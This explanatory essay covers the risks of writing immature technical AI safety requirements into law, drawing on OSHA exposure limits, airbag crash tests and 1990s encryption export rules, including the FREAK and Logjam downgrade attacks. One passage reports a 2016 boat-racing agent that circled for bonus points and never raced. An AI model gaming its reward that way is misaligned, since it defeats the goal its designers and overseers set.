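# Writing immature technical safety requirements into law: the risks of lock-in, the costs of vagueness, and ways to keep rules current

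## What is an immature technical requirement, and where in the law can it be written?

A technical requirement is a legal demand stated in technical terms. It can specify a test that a product must pass, a number it must not exceed, a method its maker must use or a feature it must have. Building codes, car safety rules and limits on factory emissions consist largely of such requirements. Lawmakers like them because a manufacturer can check a stopping distance in feet without having to guess what a word such as "safe" means. They work well where engineers have settled how to measure the danger. Engineers mostly haven't settled this for artificial intelligence, but legislators in Europe and the United States have been drafting duties to test, secure and report on advanced AI models while researchers are still working out how to do the testing.

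A requirement is immature when its measure is not yet validated, agreed among experts or stable over time. Fixing its details in law too early risks lock-in, where details that turn out to be wrong stay in force. A law that leaves the details out may instead create an empty duty, because nobody can say what would breach it. How serious either risk is depends a good deal on how the drafter words the requirement and which legal document it goes in.

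### Four ways to word one demand

Writers on regulation have sorted rules by form for decades, using a confusing number of names. Coglianese (2024), in *Rule Design*, reduces these to four types by asking whether a rule requires an action or a result, and whether it targets one link in the chain of causes or the final harm. The types are prescriptive rules, performance rules, process rules (which he calls management-based) and general duties. A drafter could use any of the four to require a developer to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

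The prescriptive version might read: "Before release, the developer shall put question set Q to the model ten times and send the scores to the regulator." Everyone knows what to do, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon. But a developer can comply even if question set Q fails to detect the danger. Coglianese would keep this form for problems that regulators understand and that are similar across firms. For other problems, it encourages box-checking and discourages firms from looking for better approaches.

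A performance version sets the result: "The developer's tests shall find at least nine in ten of the dangerous capabilities that an independent team later finds in the same model." The developer may test however it likes and improve its methods without waiting for a rule change. The difficulty is now in measuring the result, because someone has to run the independent team, decide what counts as one capability, and consider what the team misses. Coglianese warns that this form depends on a regulator who can monitor the result, since firms may otherwise meet the target as written while evading its purpose.

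When nobody can measure the result, the drafter can require a process instead: "The developer shall write down how it tests for dangerous capabilities, follow that procedure, record the results and review the procedure every year." Food processors in many countries already work this way, analysing the hazards in their own plants and planning controls for them, and US regulators place similar duties on large chemical facilities and offshore drilling. This kind of rule suits cases where no single solution fits everybody and outputs are hard to measure, as in AI testing. It makes the firm plan and keep records an inspector can read, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan is any good, and firms can follow the steps without real effort. Coglianese and Lazer noted in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that it is unclear what counts as "good management".

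The last form is an open-ended duty, such as "The developer shall take reasonable care to discover whether its model has dangerous capabilities." It contains no test that could go out of date, but it gives developers very little guidance on what to do, and its content is settled case by case, often after something has gone wrong. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI models, compares a speed limit with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". Coglianese's version of this form is a duty to avoid the accident itself, with a penalty if it happens, and he observes that regulators usually keep it as a backup to more specific rules.

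Decker's 2018 research paper for the UK Government, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches*, found that most regulatory approaches are hybrids of the two, such as a broad goal accompanied by non-binding guidelines and "safe harbours" (conduct that the authority accepts as compliant). Article 55 of the EU AI Act is also a hybrid. Its prescriptive part requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). For the method, however, it refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the duty is quite definite where such protocols exist and more open-ended where they do not.

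A rule's form is easy to confuse with its level of detail. *Science, Standards, Laws*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, described the US rules on car brakes as highly prescriptive, although a carmaker may fit any brake that passes the tests. *From Principles to Rules* classifies car crash tests as principle-based regulation, although the tests are specified in minute detail. Both labels are partly right. A performance rule leaves the design open but fixes how performance is measured, so switching to one from a prescriptive rule does not help much when the measure is the immature part.

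### Where the words sit

The same sentence has very different consequences depending on whether it appears in an Act of Congress or on a regulator's web page of advice. The table lists the usual places for a requirement, from the hardest to change to the weakest in effect. Despite its name, an EU "Regulation" such as the AI Act is a statute passed by the European Parliament and the Council, not a regulation issued by an agency.

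| Place | Who can change it | Rough time to change | How strongly it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Eight months in a hurry; often several years | Fully |
| Annex to a statute | The legislature, or the executive if the statute allows | As for a statute, or as for a delegated act | Fully |
| Delegated or implementing act (EU) | The European Commission, under a veto by Parliament or Council (delegated) or a committee of member states (implementing) | Several months to two years | Fully |
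| Agency regulation | The agency, usually after public consultation | One year to several | Fully, within the powers the statute gives |
| Technical standard | A standards body, by consensus | Two to four years | Voluntary, though following it may bring a legal benefit |
| Code of practice | Its drafters, with the authority's approval | About a year | Voluntary; one way to show compliance |
| Guidance | The authority alone | Weeks, sometimes far longer | Does not bind firms |

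The times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary by country. In the EU, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legislators had split them from a larger package and rushed them through to beat a 2 August deadline (White & Case, 2026, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), so eight months is close to the minimum for a statute. The AI Act itself took from April 2021 to August 2024 (Ojanen, 2025, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*).

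Lower-level texts appear faster, though less reliably than one might expect. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission found adequate, came out on 10 July 2025 (*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, 2026), eleven months after the Act entered into force. The Commission's guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026), nearly two years after the Act entered into force, although guidance should be quicker still because one authority can issue it alone.

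The places in the table also depend on one another. The legislature had to amend the statute because the standards, common specifications and guidelines beneath it were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the Omnibus was to let companies have these documents before the duties for high-risk systems began.

How quickly a requirement can be updated is only one consideration in choosing where to write it. *From Principles to Rules* recommends leaving details that need frequent updating to whoever can update them most easily, but it also considers who has the expertise, whose incentives match the purpose of the rule, and whether those higher up can supervise those lower down. In AI these considerations conflict, because companies have most of the expertise, along with private information about their own models, but their incentives worry the public.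 For policies that tie safety measures to what a model can do, the paper recommended that regulators start by overseeing the ones companies write for themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, similarly recommends broad binding principles and a regulator with enough freedom to revise the rules beneath them that they do not "ossify".

### Three tests of maturity

A requirement is ready for binding text if it passes three tests, which combine questions that *From Principles to Rules* raises for policymakers. The tests are tracking (whether the measure tracks the harm), agreement (whether experts agree on how to take the measurement) and durability (whether the measure is likely to stay valid for the life of the rule).

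The US braking rule, which Hyperdimensional quotes at some length, passes all of them. Brakes lose power as they heat up, an effect called fade. So the rule requires a vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds to stop five times from 60 miles per hour, losing at least 15 feet per second of speed in every second, and then to do it ten times in a second test. At that rate a car moving at 88 feet per second (60 miles per hour) comes to rest in about six seconds, and the distance it needs follows from school physics:

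88² ÷ (2 × 15) ≈ 258 feet

Deceleration is still a proxy, since low deceleration does not itself hurt anyone, but few steps separate it from the harm. A car that needs 400 feet to stop will hit things that a car needing 258 feet will not. Engineers do not dispute how to measure speed and time, and the relation between deceleration and stopping distance will be the same in thirty years, whatever the brakes are made of.

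The prescriptive AI clause from earlier could include a pass mark, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above 60 per cent on question set Q. This rule would fail first on tracking, because a score depends on the testers' skill as well as the model. Testers can draw out hidden abilities by rewording prompts, giving the model tools or training it a little further. *From Principles to Rules* reports that this process, known as elicitation, can raise observed capability significantly. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did too little elicitation. A high score may also be misleading, if answering questions about a pathogen is a poor guide to success in a laboratory.

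The same paper cites a survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, 98 per cent of whom agreed that leading laboratories should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. Yet it found no established best practice for doing so, and called the field more art than science. If a legislature hears that experts agree on the need for tests, but not that they have no common view of which tests to use, it may write more detail than the experts could defend. Test procedures do not look durable either, because the best elicitation method differs from model to model, and one that suits this year's systems may understate the capabilities of next year's. Those judgements date from July 2024 and evaluation has moved on since, but in April 2026 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still set out unsolved problems for each part of the risk management process.

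The tests should be kept separate because failing each one calls for a different remedy. A measure that tracks the harm today but will soon be outdated can still be binding if it is written where it can be amended quickly. Easy amendment doesn't help if the measure never tracked the harm. When experts agree on the aim but disagree on the method, a process requirement can at least make each developer choose a method and defend it.

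Hyperdimensional draws a stricter conclusion. It argues that science should come first, then technical standards, then law, and that nobody could yet write rules for AI models like those for brakes. This seems right about rules of that kind, at least for dangerous capabilities. But legislators can still draft a principle before anyone knows exactly what conduct would satisfy it. Hyperdimensional would object that liability without agreed standards exposes developers to blame for any misuse of their models, even when they did nothing wrong. That worry applies most to duties defined only by outcomes, and less to a duty of reasonable care or a duty to follow a documented procedure.

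Rules do not always become more detailed as regulators learn more. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. These requirements proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the regulators moved towards broader principles.

### Knowing too late and moving too slowly

The bind that immature requirements create is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can steer a technology easily only while it is young, when too little is known about its harmful effects to justify steering it; yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing shape and its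 effects show only once people deploy it at scale. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. Many who cite him overlook these remedies, a neglect that Genus and Stirling (2018) set out to correct in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The remedies bear on where in the law a drafter puts a requirement as much as on how the drafter words it.

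The "pacing problem" is that law changes too slowly to keep up with technology. The phrase is the subtitle of a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that the gap is widening from both sides, because technologies develop faster while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. He gives an example from US air pollution law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. A faster legislature would still face Collingridge's difficulty, because it would still lack the knowledge it needed. Congress needed no new knowledge to avoid the ozone problem, since it could have written the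 duties to allow for the updates the statute required.

Technology-neutral drafting tries to ease both difficulties by describing functions and effects instead of particular technologies, so that existing rules cover new techniques. An emissions trading scheme, for example, caps carbon and lets firms choose how to meet the cap. Ojanen traces the principle in EU law to the telecommunications rules of 2002, which on the whole adapted well to later networks. But general wording reduces legal certainty because it leaves more for courts, agencies and standards bodies to decide. In AI, some of those decisions concern fairness and rights, and Ojanen would rather see elected politicians make them openly.

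The AI Act shows the limits of technological neutrality. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, with a deliberately broad definition of an AI system. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no single intended use, and the proposal did not properly cover the model behind it. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate applications, not the technology itself. Ojanen concedes that the additions depart from neutrality, and argues that they made the Act more future-proof, because without them it would have missed the most important systems of its day. His argument about scope is persuasive, but a broad definition of AI doesn't help determine whether the 10^25 threshold will keep identifying the right models.

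## How does a technical requirement in binding text go wrong?

The 10^25 threshold is a proxy. Legislators wanted to single out dangerous AI models but could not measure danger, so they used the number of arithmetic operations instead. Most technical requirements depend on a substitution like this. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics".

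The idea comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, because that was easier to program than a reward for winning. Instead of racing, the agent drove in tight circles through the same bonus items, hitting other boats and sometimes catching fire, and scored very well. The researchers wanted the agent to win races (the ideal specification), rewarded it for points (the design specification), and got an agent that circled for bonuses (the revealed specification). In law, these correspond to a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once officials and courts apply it.

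A rule can fail its purpose by covering too much or too little. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. If its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. Some mismatch is acceptable for the sake of clarity. Even a speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones.

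Nevada's 2011 statute on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress expected digital tape to take over home recording and put a royalty on digital recorders, but the Act's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, while acknowledging that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

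Overinclusive rules tend to get noticed because the people they wrongly cover have good reason to complain. Regulated firms are content with an underinclusive safety rule, and the people it fails to protect may not know about the gap.

### How a proxy drifts away from the harm

Nevada's mistake came from careless drafting. Drift is harder to avoid, because the measure may be a good one when lawmakers choose it. They usually write the measure into law without the reasons for it. When the facts behind it change, inspectors keep checking the same thing, and compliance figures look as good as before.

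The change can come from technology, as it did with tape and hard drives, or from science, when researchers find a danger at levels they had thought safe. It can also come from the regulated parties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so on the accepted reading it was not "in orbit". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording only in 1979.

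AI evaluation has a similar problem. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that metrics degrade once developers optimise for them. The usual response is to replace a degraded test with a harder one, which leaves overseers always catching up. Catching up is even harder when the measure is written into law, as computing thresholds and export limits on encryption have both shown.

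### When the minimum becomes the most that anyone does

A number in a rule gives managers a target they can budget for. A firm that exceeds the number pays for the extra safety and gets no legal credit for it, while a competitor that only meets it can charge less. Inspectors check whether firms meet the number, lawyers point to it after an accident, and eventually engineers design to it without asking where it came from.

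This is plausible, but the history of workplace chemicals supports only part of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, acknowledges that many of its own limits are out of date, but also reports that many large industrial companies have felt obliged to supplement them with internal guidelines. Large companies employ toxicologists and worry about lawsuits. A small workshop probably has neither the staff nor the inclination to question the government's limits, so it is more likely to do only what the law requires. US law does require suppliers' safety data sheets to list a widely respected set of recommended limits next to the legal ones, so a small employer can see the recommended limits but doesn't have to meet them.

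### How compliance creates defenders

A rule can outlive its reasons because people come to depend on it. Firms buy equipment to satisfy it, train staff in it and pay auditors to certify it, and changing the rule would waste some of that spending. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call such statutes "sticky" because the compliance regimes they create develop their own constituencies, and inertia keeps even a badly designed law in place. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds the standard argument from the economics of politics. A few established firms gain a lot from a rule that suits them, while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the firms organise better than the people who bear the costs.

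Both works argue for leaving new technology mostly to general law and the courts. Their case here is more theoretical than empirical, but one of their examples is good. In 1975 California began to require that the foam in furniture withstand a small open flame for twelve seconds. Manufacturers met the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals, and few wanted to make a separate sofa for California, so the rule became in effect national. Evidence later grew that some of the chemicals were harmful. The companies that sold them lobbied to keep the test, because much of their market depended on it. California did not replace it with a smouldering test until 2013.

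Resistance from a minority of an industry can be enough to stop a change. Industry as a whole often favoured changing US exposure limits, but a minority prevented it.

### How procedure froze the exposure limits

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 and gave the new regulator, OSHA, two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards without public comment or hearings. Under this provision, OSHA issued about 425 permissible exposure limits in 1971, which cap the concentration of a substance in workplace air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. About 400 of them came from a list published in 1968 by a private scientific association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Congress meant the adopted standards as a starting point, and according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014),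 a Senate report called it essential that such standards be "constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew.

Changing a limit took more steps than adopting one had. The Act required OSHA to give notice, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asked for one, and the courts added further requirements. In 1977 OSHA concluded that benzene causes leukaemia and cut its limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk at the old one. The 1 ppm limit did not take effect until 1987. By 1988 OSHA had completed only 24 standards for specific substances, and it calculated that at this pace, reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades.

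So in 1989 OSHA issued a single rule covering 428 substances. It lowered 212 exposure limits, added 164 new ones and left the other 52 largely unchanged. Unlike in earlier standards, OSHA did not quantify each chemical's risk. It generally looked for studies showing harm below the existing limit and, where it found them, set a lower limit with a margin for safety. It also surveyed 5,700 firms about costs, and expected the rule to prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

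Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had grouped too many substances together on too little evidence. The trade union federation AFL-CIO also sued, because it thought the limits were too weak. Together they challenged the limits for only 23 of the 428 substances, but in July 1992 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*. The judges allowed OSHA to cover many substances in one rule, but held that each limit must "stand independently", with its own evidence and explanation. They found that OSHA had not estimated the risks of individual substances, justified its safety margins or shown that firms in each industry could comply. OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

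The decision is defensible as a reading of the Act, but it protected the limits with the least evidence behind them. Nobody had ever required OSHA to show that the 1971 limits could "stand independently", and they remained in force because they had been adopted first.

Administrative lawyers call this ossification. Procedures and court review pile up until an agency can hardly update its rules, or stops trying. OSHA tried again in 1995, when it and a federal research institute picked out 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and then to seven, and spent several years on detailed analysis. It then dropped the project, partly because exposure to some of the seven had already fallen and partly because the remaining analysis would have cost too much. In October 2014 OSHA announced that 95 per cent of its exposure limits, which cover fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971.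 It has since tightened the limits for silica (2016) and beryllium (2017), which hardly changes that share.

The federal workplace limit for trichloroethylene, a solvent for degreasing metal, shows how outdated a number in binding text can become. The limit in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* is 100 ppm and comes from a 1967 consensus standard. California, which sets its own limits, has had 25 ppm since 1988. In November 2026 a state board proposed lowering that to 0.24 ppm, about one four-hundredth of the federal figure. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026), the board reasoned that a full career at 25 ppm would cause cancer in 106 of every 1,000 workers, against a target of one. The 1988 limit was set before scientists had confirmed that the solvent causes cancer in humans. The board relied on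 a federal risk assessment from 2011, so even a state with a record of updating its limits took fifteen years to act on it. In December 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a ban under a different statute, which companies challenged in court, but OSHA's limit stayed at 100 ppm.

### How a crash test shaped the airbag

The US airbag rule went wrong in another way, because its test influenced what manufacturers built. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 required crash tests into a solid barrier at up to 30 mph, with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in each front seat. The forces on the dummies had to stay within set limits. Testing without seat belts made sense in 1984, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) settled the rule, because only about one American in seven wore a belt. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory, with full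 effect for cars from the 1998 model year and for light trucks a year later.

In a crash, an airbag has only a few hundredths of a second to fill before an unbelted man reaches it, so manufacturers fitted powerful inflators. The bag could hit a child in the passenger seat, or a short driver sitting close to the wheel, while it was still inflating. The compliance test included no dummies of those sizes, so a car could pass even if its airbag would kill a child or a short driver.

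NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and over nine in ten of those passengers were children or infants. More than 80 per cent of the victims were unbelted or wrongly restrained. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives over a longer period, from 1987 to 2017. The benefit is much larger than the harm, but it does not justify the test, because gentler bags could have avoided many of the deaths and small children had little to gain from a bag designed to stop an adult.

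People disagree about how much the test is to blame. As a performance rule, the standard allowed inflators that could fire at two strengths. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, argued that carmakers had chosen cheap single-strength ones. The carmakers answered that the unbelted test left them little choice. Both arguments have some merit, since carmakers were free to do better than the test required, but the cheapest design that passes is the most likely to spread.

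NHTSA began with partial remedies, allowing cut-off switches in May 1995 for vehicles without a usable back seat and ordering stronger warning labels in November 1996. The main change came in March 1997, when it let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a milder sled test so that they could weaken their airbags by 20 to 35 per cent. Congress ordered a permanent solution in 1998. The resulting rule of May 2000 added dummies representing infants, young children and small women, cut the top speed of the unbelted barrier test to 25 mph, and applied in stages from September 2003. Nearly nine in ten of the deaths that NHTSA counted were in vehicles made before the 1998 model year.

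### Why the airbag test changed and the exposure limits did not

NHTSA has not always been this quick. It first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969 and took fifteen years to arrive at the 1984 rule, after changing its mind and losing in the Supreme Court. Carmakers fought that requirement for most of the period. In August 1996, by contrast, their trade association petitioned for the weaker test, so the agency and the firms wanted the same thing.

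The cause of the deaths was also hard to dispute. Investigators could establish that an airbag had killed a child in a minor collision. A worker who develops cancer thirty years after breathing a solvent can rarely prove what caused it, and an inspector who visits the factory will find nothing illegal. California's furniture test supports this explanation. Like the airbag test, it was a single test and much simpler to rewrite than 400 exposure limits, but the damage from the chemicals was slow and hard to trace, and the test lasted 38 years.

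The legal work differed too. NHTSA had to fix one test procedure, and courts uphold its rules unless they are arbitrary. OSHA had to update hundreds of limits, each needing its own proof, under a statute that requires judges to take what the Eleventh Circuit called a "harder look". Support for change could not make up for this heavier legal burden. The 1989 update had wide backing from industry and labour, and in 2011 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, still favoured new limits.

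Deadlines may also matter, since Congress gave NHTSA one in 1998. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* describes testimony that nine of 58 OSHA standards had statutory deadlines and that those nine took half as long on average. But Congress may set deadlines mostly for rules that already have momentum, so the deadlines probably explain only part of the difference.

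### Were these cases picked because they failed?

The airbag and furniture tests show that a mandated test can distort a product, but not how often this happens. Choosing only bad examples would make technical rules in general look bad. The braking rule, for instance, has aged well, but nobody writes case studies about it.

The exposure limits are different because they form a complete set, so the failures can be counted. The 1989 rule lowered 212 existing limits and kept about 52. OSHA (1993) lists another 168 substances in its tables that the agency had not considered, because it looked only at those for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit. So in OSHA's view, the science had made roughly half of some 430 old limits outdated after 18 years. The court found too little evidence for that view, and the union thought the method missed other weak limits, so the true share could be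 lower or higher. Half is still a high share, given that a chemical's effect on the human body is so stable.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the OSHA safety and health standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. OSHA is an extreme case. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50 per cent longer than EPA to set a standard, so a drafter should not assume seven years for every regulator. But GAO's average covers only the standards that OSHA finished, and so leaves out seven chemicals that OSHA studied and gave up on in the 1990s.

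## What happened when export law fixed the strength of encryption?

In the 1990s, US export law set numerical limits on the strength of encryption, as it did on the speed of computers. Limits on encryption go out of date even if nobody learns anything new, because attackers' computers keep getting faster. Workplace exposure limits, by contrast, became outdated only as scientists learned more, because a solvent does the same damage to a worker's body today as it did in 1971. The government gave up most of the encryption limits in 2000, but attackers could still exploit the resulting weaknesses fifteen years later.

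Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of an attacker who tries them one by one.

This applies to symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one key. Two computers that have not communicated before must first agree on that key, often with a public-key method such as RSA. An RSA key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. An attacker can break it by factoring that product into the two primes, which takes far less work than trying every possible key. RSA keys therefore have to be much longer to give the same protection, and export law set separate limits for the two kinds of key.

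### How the limits rose and fell away

In the early 1990s, companies that sold software abroad generally had to limit it to 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit RSA keys. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls this a compromise. In theory, the keys were weak enough for the National Security Agency (NSA) to break when it intercepted foreign communications, but strong enough for business.

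In January 1996 seven cryptographers and computer scientists worked out what such keys were worth. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, started from a $200 programmable chip that could test 30 million keys per second. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, and on average an attacker finds the right one halfway through:

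2^39 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 18,300 seconds, or about five hours

They did the same for bigger budgets and for the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own cipher for unclassified data. The 16 extra bits multiply the work by 65,536.

| Attacker's equipment | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One chip on a card, $400 | 5 hours | About 38 years |
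| 25 programmable chips, $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| Custom chips, $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Custom chips, $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

They concluded that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection". Two graduate students in Paris had already broken a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. An intelligence agency could still break 56-bit keys more easily than a petty criminal could, but faster computers were steadily closing that gap.

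Blaze and colleagues also estimated how fast a key of fixed length weakens. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the key loses one bit of protection every 18 months, or about 14 bits in 20 years. They considered 75 bits the minimum in 1996, so they recommended at least 90 for new systems whose secrets had to last 20 years. Longer keys were hardly more expensive to use. Anyone drafting a limit in 1996 could have used these estimates to work out roughly when it would become obsolete.

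Eleven months later the government wrote a 40-bit key length into a new regulation. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved most commercial encryption from the arms export list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Mass-market software qualified for the quickest review, seven working days, if it used 40-bit keys and exchanged them with RSA keys of no more than 512 bits. It also had to use either RC2 or RC4, ciphers that both belonged to one company, RSA Data Security.

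Exporters could sell encryption of up to 56 bits for two years if they promised to help build "key recovery", a system that would let officials with legal authority decrypt messages without the user's knowledge. Exporters had to submit a business plan and report progress every six months. Holders of the spare keys would have to hand them over within two hours of a request. Hardly any of this infrastructure existed yet, so the government was making a technical limit depend on technology it hoped industry would invent.

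In the order behind the rule, President Clinton also exempted encryption from export law's normal requirement that officials consider whether foreign buyers could get the same product elsewhere. He said the facts were too secret for public or judicial review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a defence of the policy written around the end of 1998, disputed that foreign products seriously threatened American sales. It counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, against 963 American ones. It also reported that the bureau had approved 1,575 encryption licences in the 1998 fiscal year and denied 13. A company that expected a refusal could ship the weak version instead, so the low number of refusals doesn't show that the controls were mild.

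In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, unveiled a machine that broke DES. US officials had maintained that breaking a single DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. EFF built its machine in under a year for less than $250,000, using an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. The machine tested 88 billion keys per second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, since it had tested only about a quarter of the possible keys, but the average search would still have taken under five days.

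Two months later, the government announced looser export rules. The new rule, published in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (1998), on 31 December, dropped the requirement that exporters of 56-bit products have key-recovery plans. It also let banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants in approved countries buy encryption products with keys of any length. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any key length to almost all non-government customers, usually after a technical review.

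The DES machine probably made the old position harder to defend in public, but the two-year arrangement for 56-bit products was due to expire at the end of 1998 anyway, and the Bureau of Export Administration attributed the change to discussions with industry. The commercial pressure came from companies that wanted to sell software for online shopping and banking.

### How attackers revived the export keys

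By then, the export limits had shaped the protocol that protects web traffic. Netscape designed this protocol, SSL, in the 1990s, and its successor is called TLS. American servers had to work with both American and foreign browsers, so the designers had the browser send a list of the encryption methods it accepted and let the server pick one. Some of the methods were deliberately weak "export" versions. The internet's standards body kept them in TLS 1.0 in 1999, a year before the government lifted most of the limits. After that, nobody had to support the weak methods, but many servers still did because the usual advice was to accept every method to avoid turning visitors away.

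Experts mostly ignored the leftovers. According to Green, they had three reasons: modern browsers did not ask for export keys, hardly any servers were thought to offer them, and factoring a 512-bit key for each connection was too much trouble. In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed an attack called FREAK, which showed that all three were mistaken. It is a downgrade attack, meaning that an attacker tricks two computers into using weaker protection than both of them support. It works like this:

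1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary RSA connection. This first message travels unencrypted.
2. An attacker on the network between them alters the message so that it asks for export RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which it signs with its genuine long-term key.
4. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it. Because of a bug in widely used software, including Apple's and the OpenSSL library on Android phones, it accepts.
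5. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both sides will derive their session keys. The attacker, having factored the weak key, decrypts that secret.
6. The attacker can now read everything the two sides send and insert whatever it likes.

Factoring an export key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented cloud computing. That would be slow for one connection, but Apache, a popular web server program, by default created one export key at startup and reused it until someone restarted the server. An attacker who factored that key could impersonate the site for weeks. The attacker also needed a position between the user and the site, which internet providers and operators of public wireless networks already have, as Edge (2015) pointed out in *The FREAK crypto downgrade attack*.

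Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted export RSA. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website. The 36.7 per cent figure needs some care, because the attack worked only on visitors with faulty browsers, and many of the servers belonged to a few large companies that deliver other firms' web pages. When those companies changed their settings, the share fell to 6.5 per cent within a week. Among the million most popular domain names it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent, so most separately run sites had not yet changed theirs.

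Logjam came two months after FREAK and used the same trick against Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that both sides know, and the export version limited this prime to 512 bits. FREAK relied on a fault in browser software that a patch could fix, but Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server signs its prime but not its choice of method, so a browser can't distinguish an export exchange from an ordinary one that happens to use a short prime.

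*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 per cent of the 539,000 secure sites among the top million domains, or roughly 45,000, were vulnerable. Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and 92 per cent of these sites used one of two primes that came built into server programs. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could break a typical connection in 70 seconds. By 2017 better software and hardware had cut the week of computation to about two days. Browser makers responded to the attack by refusing short primes.

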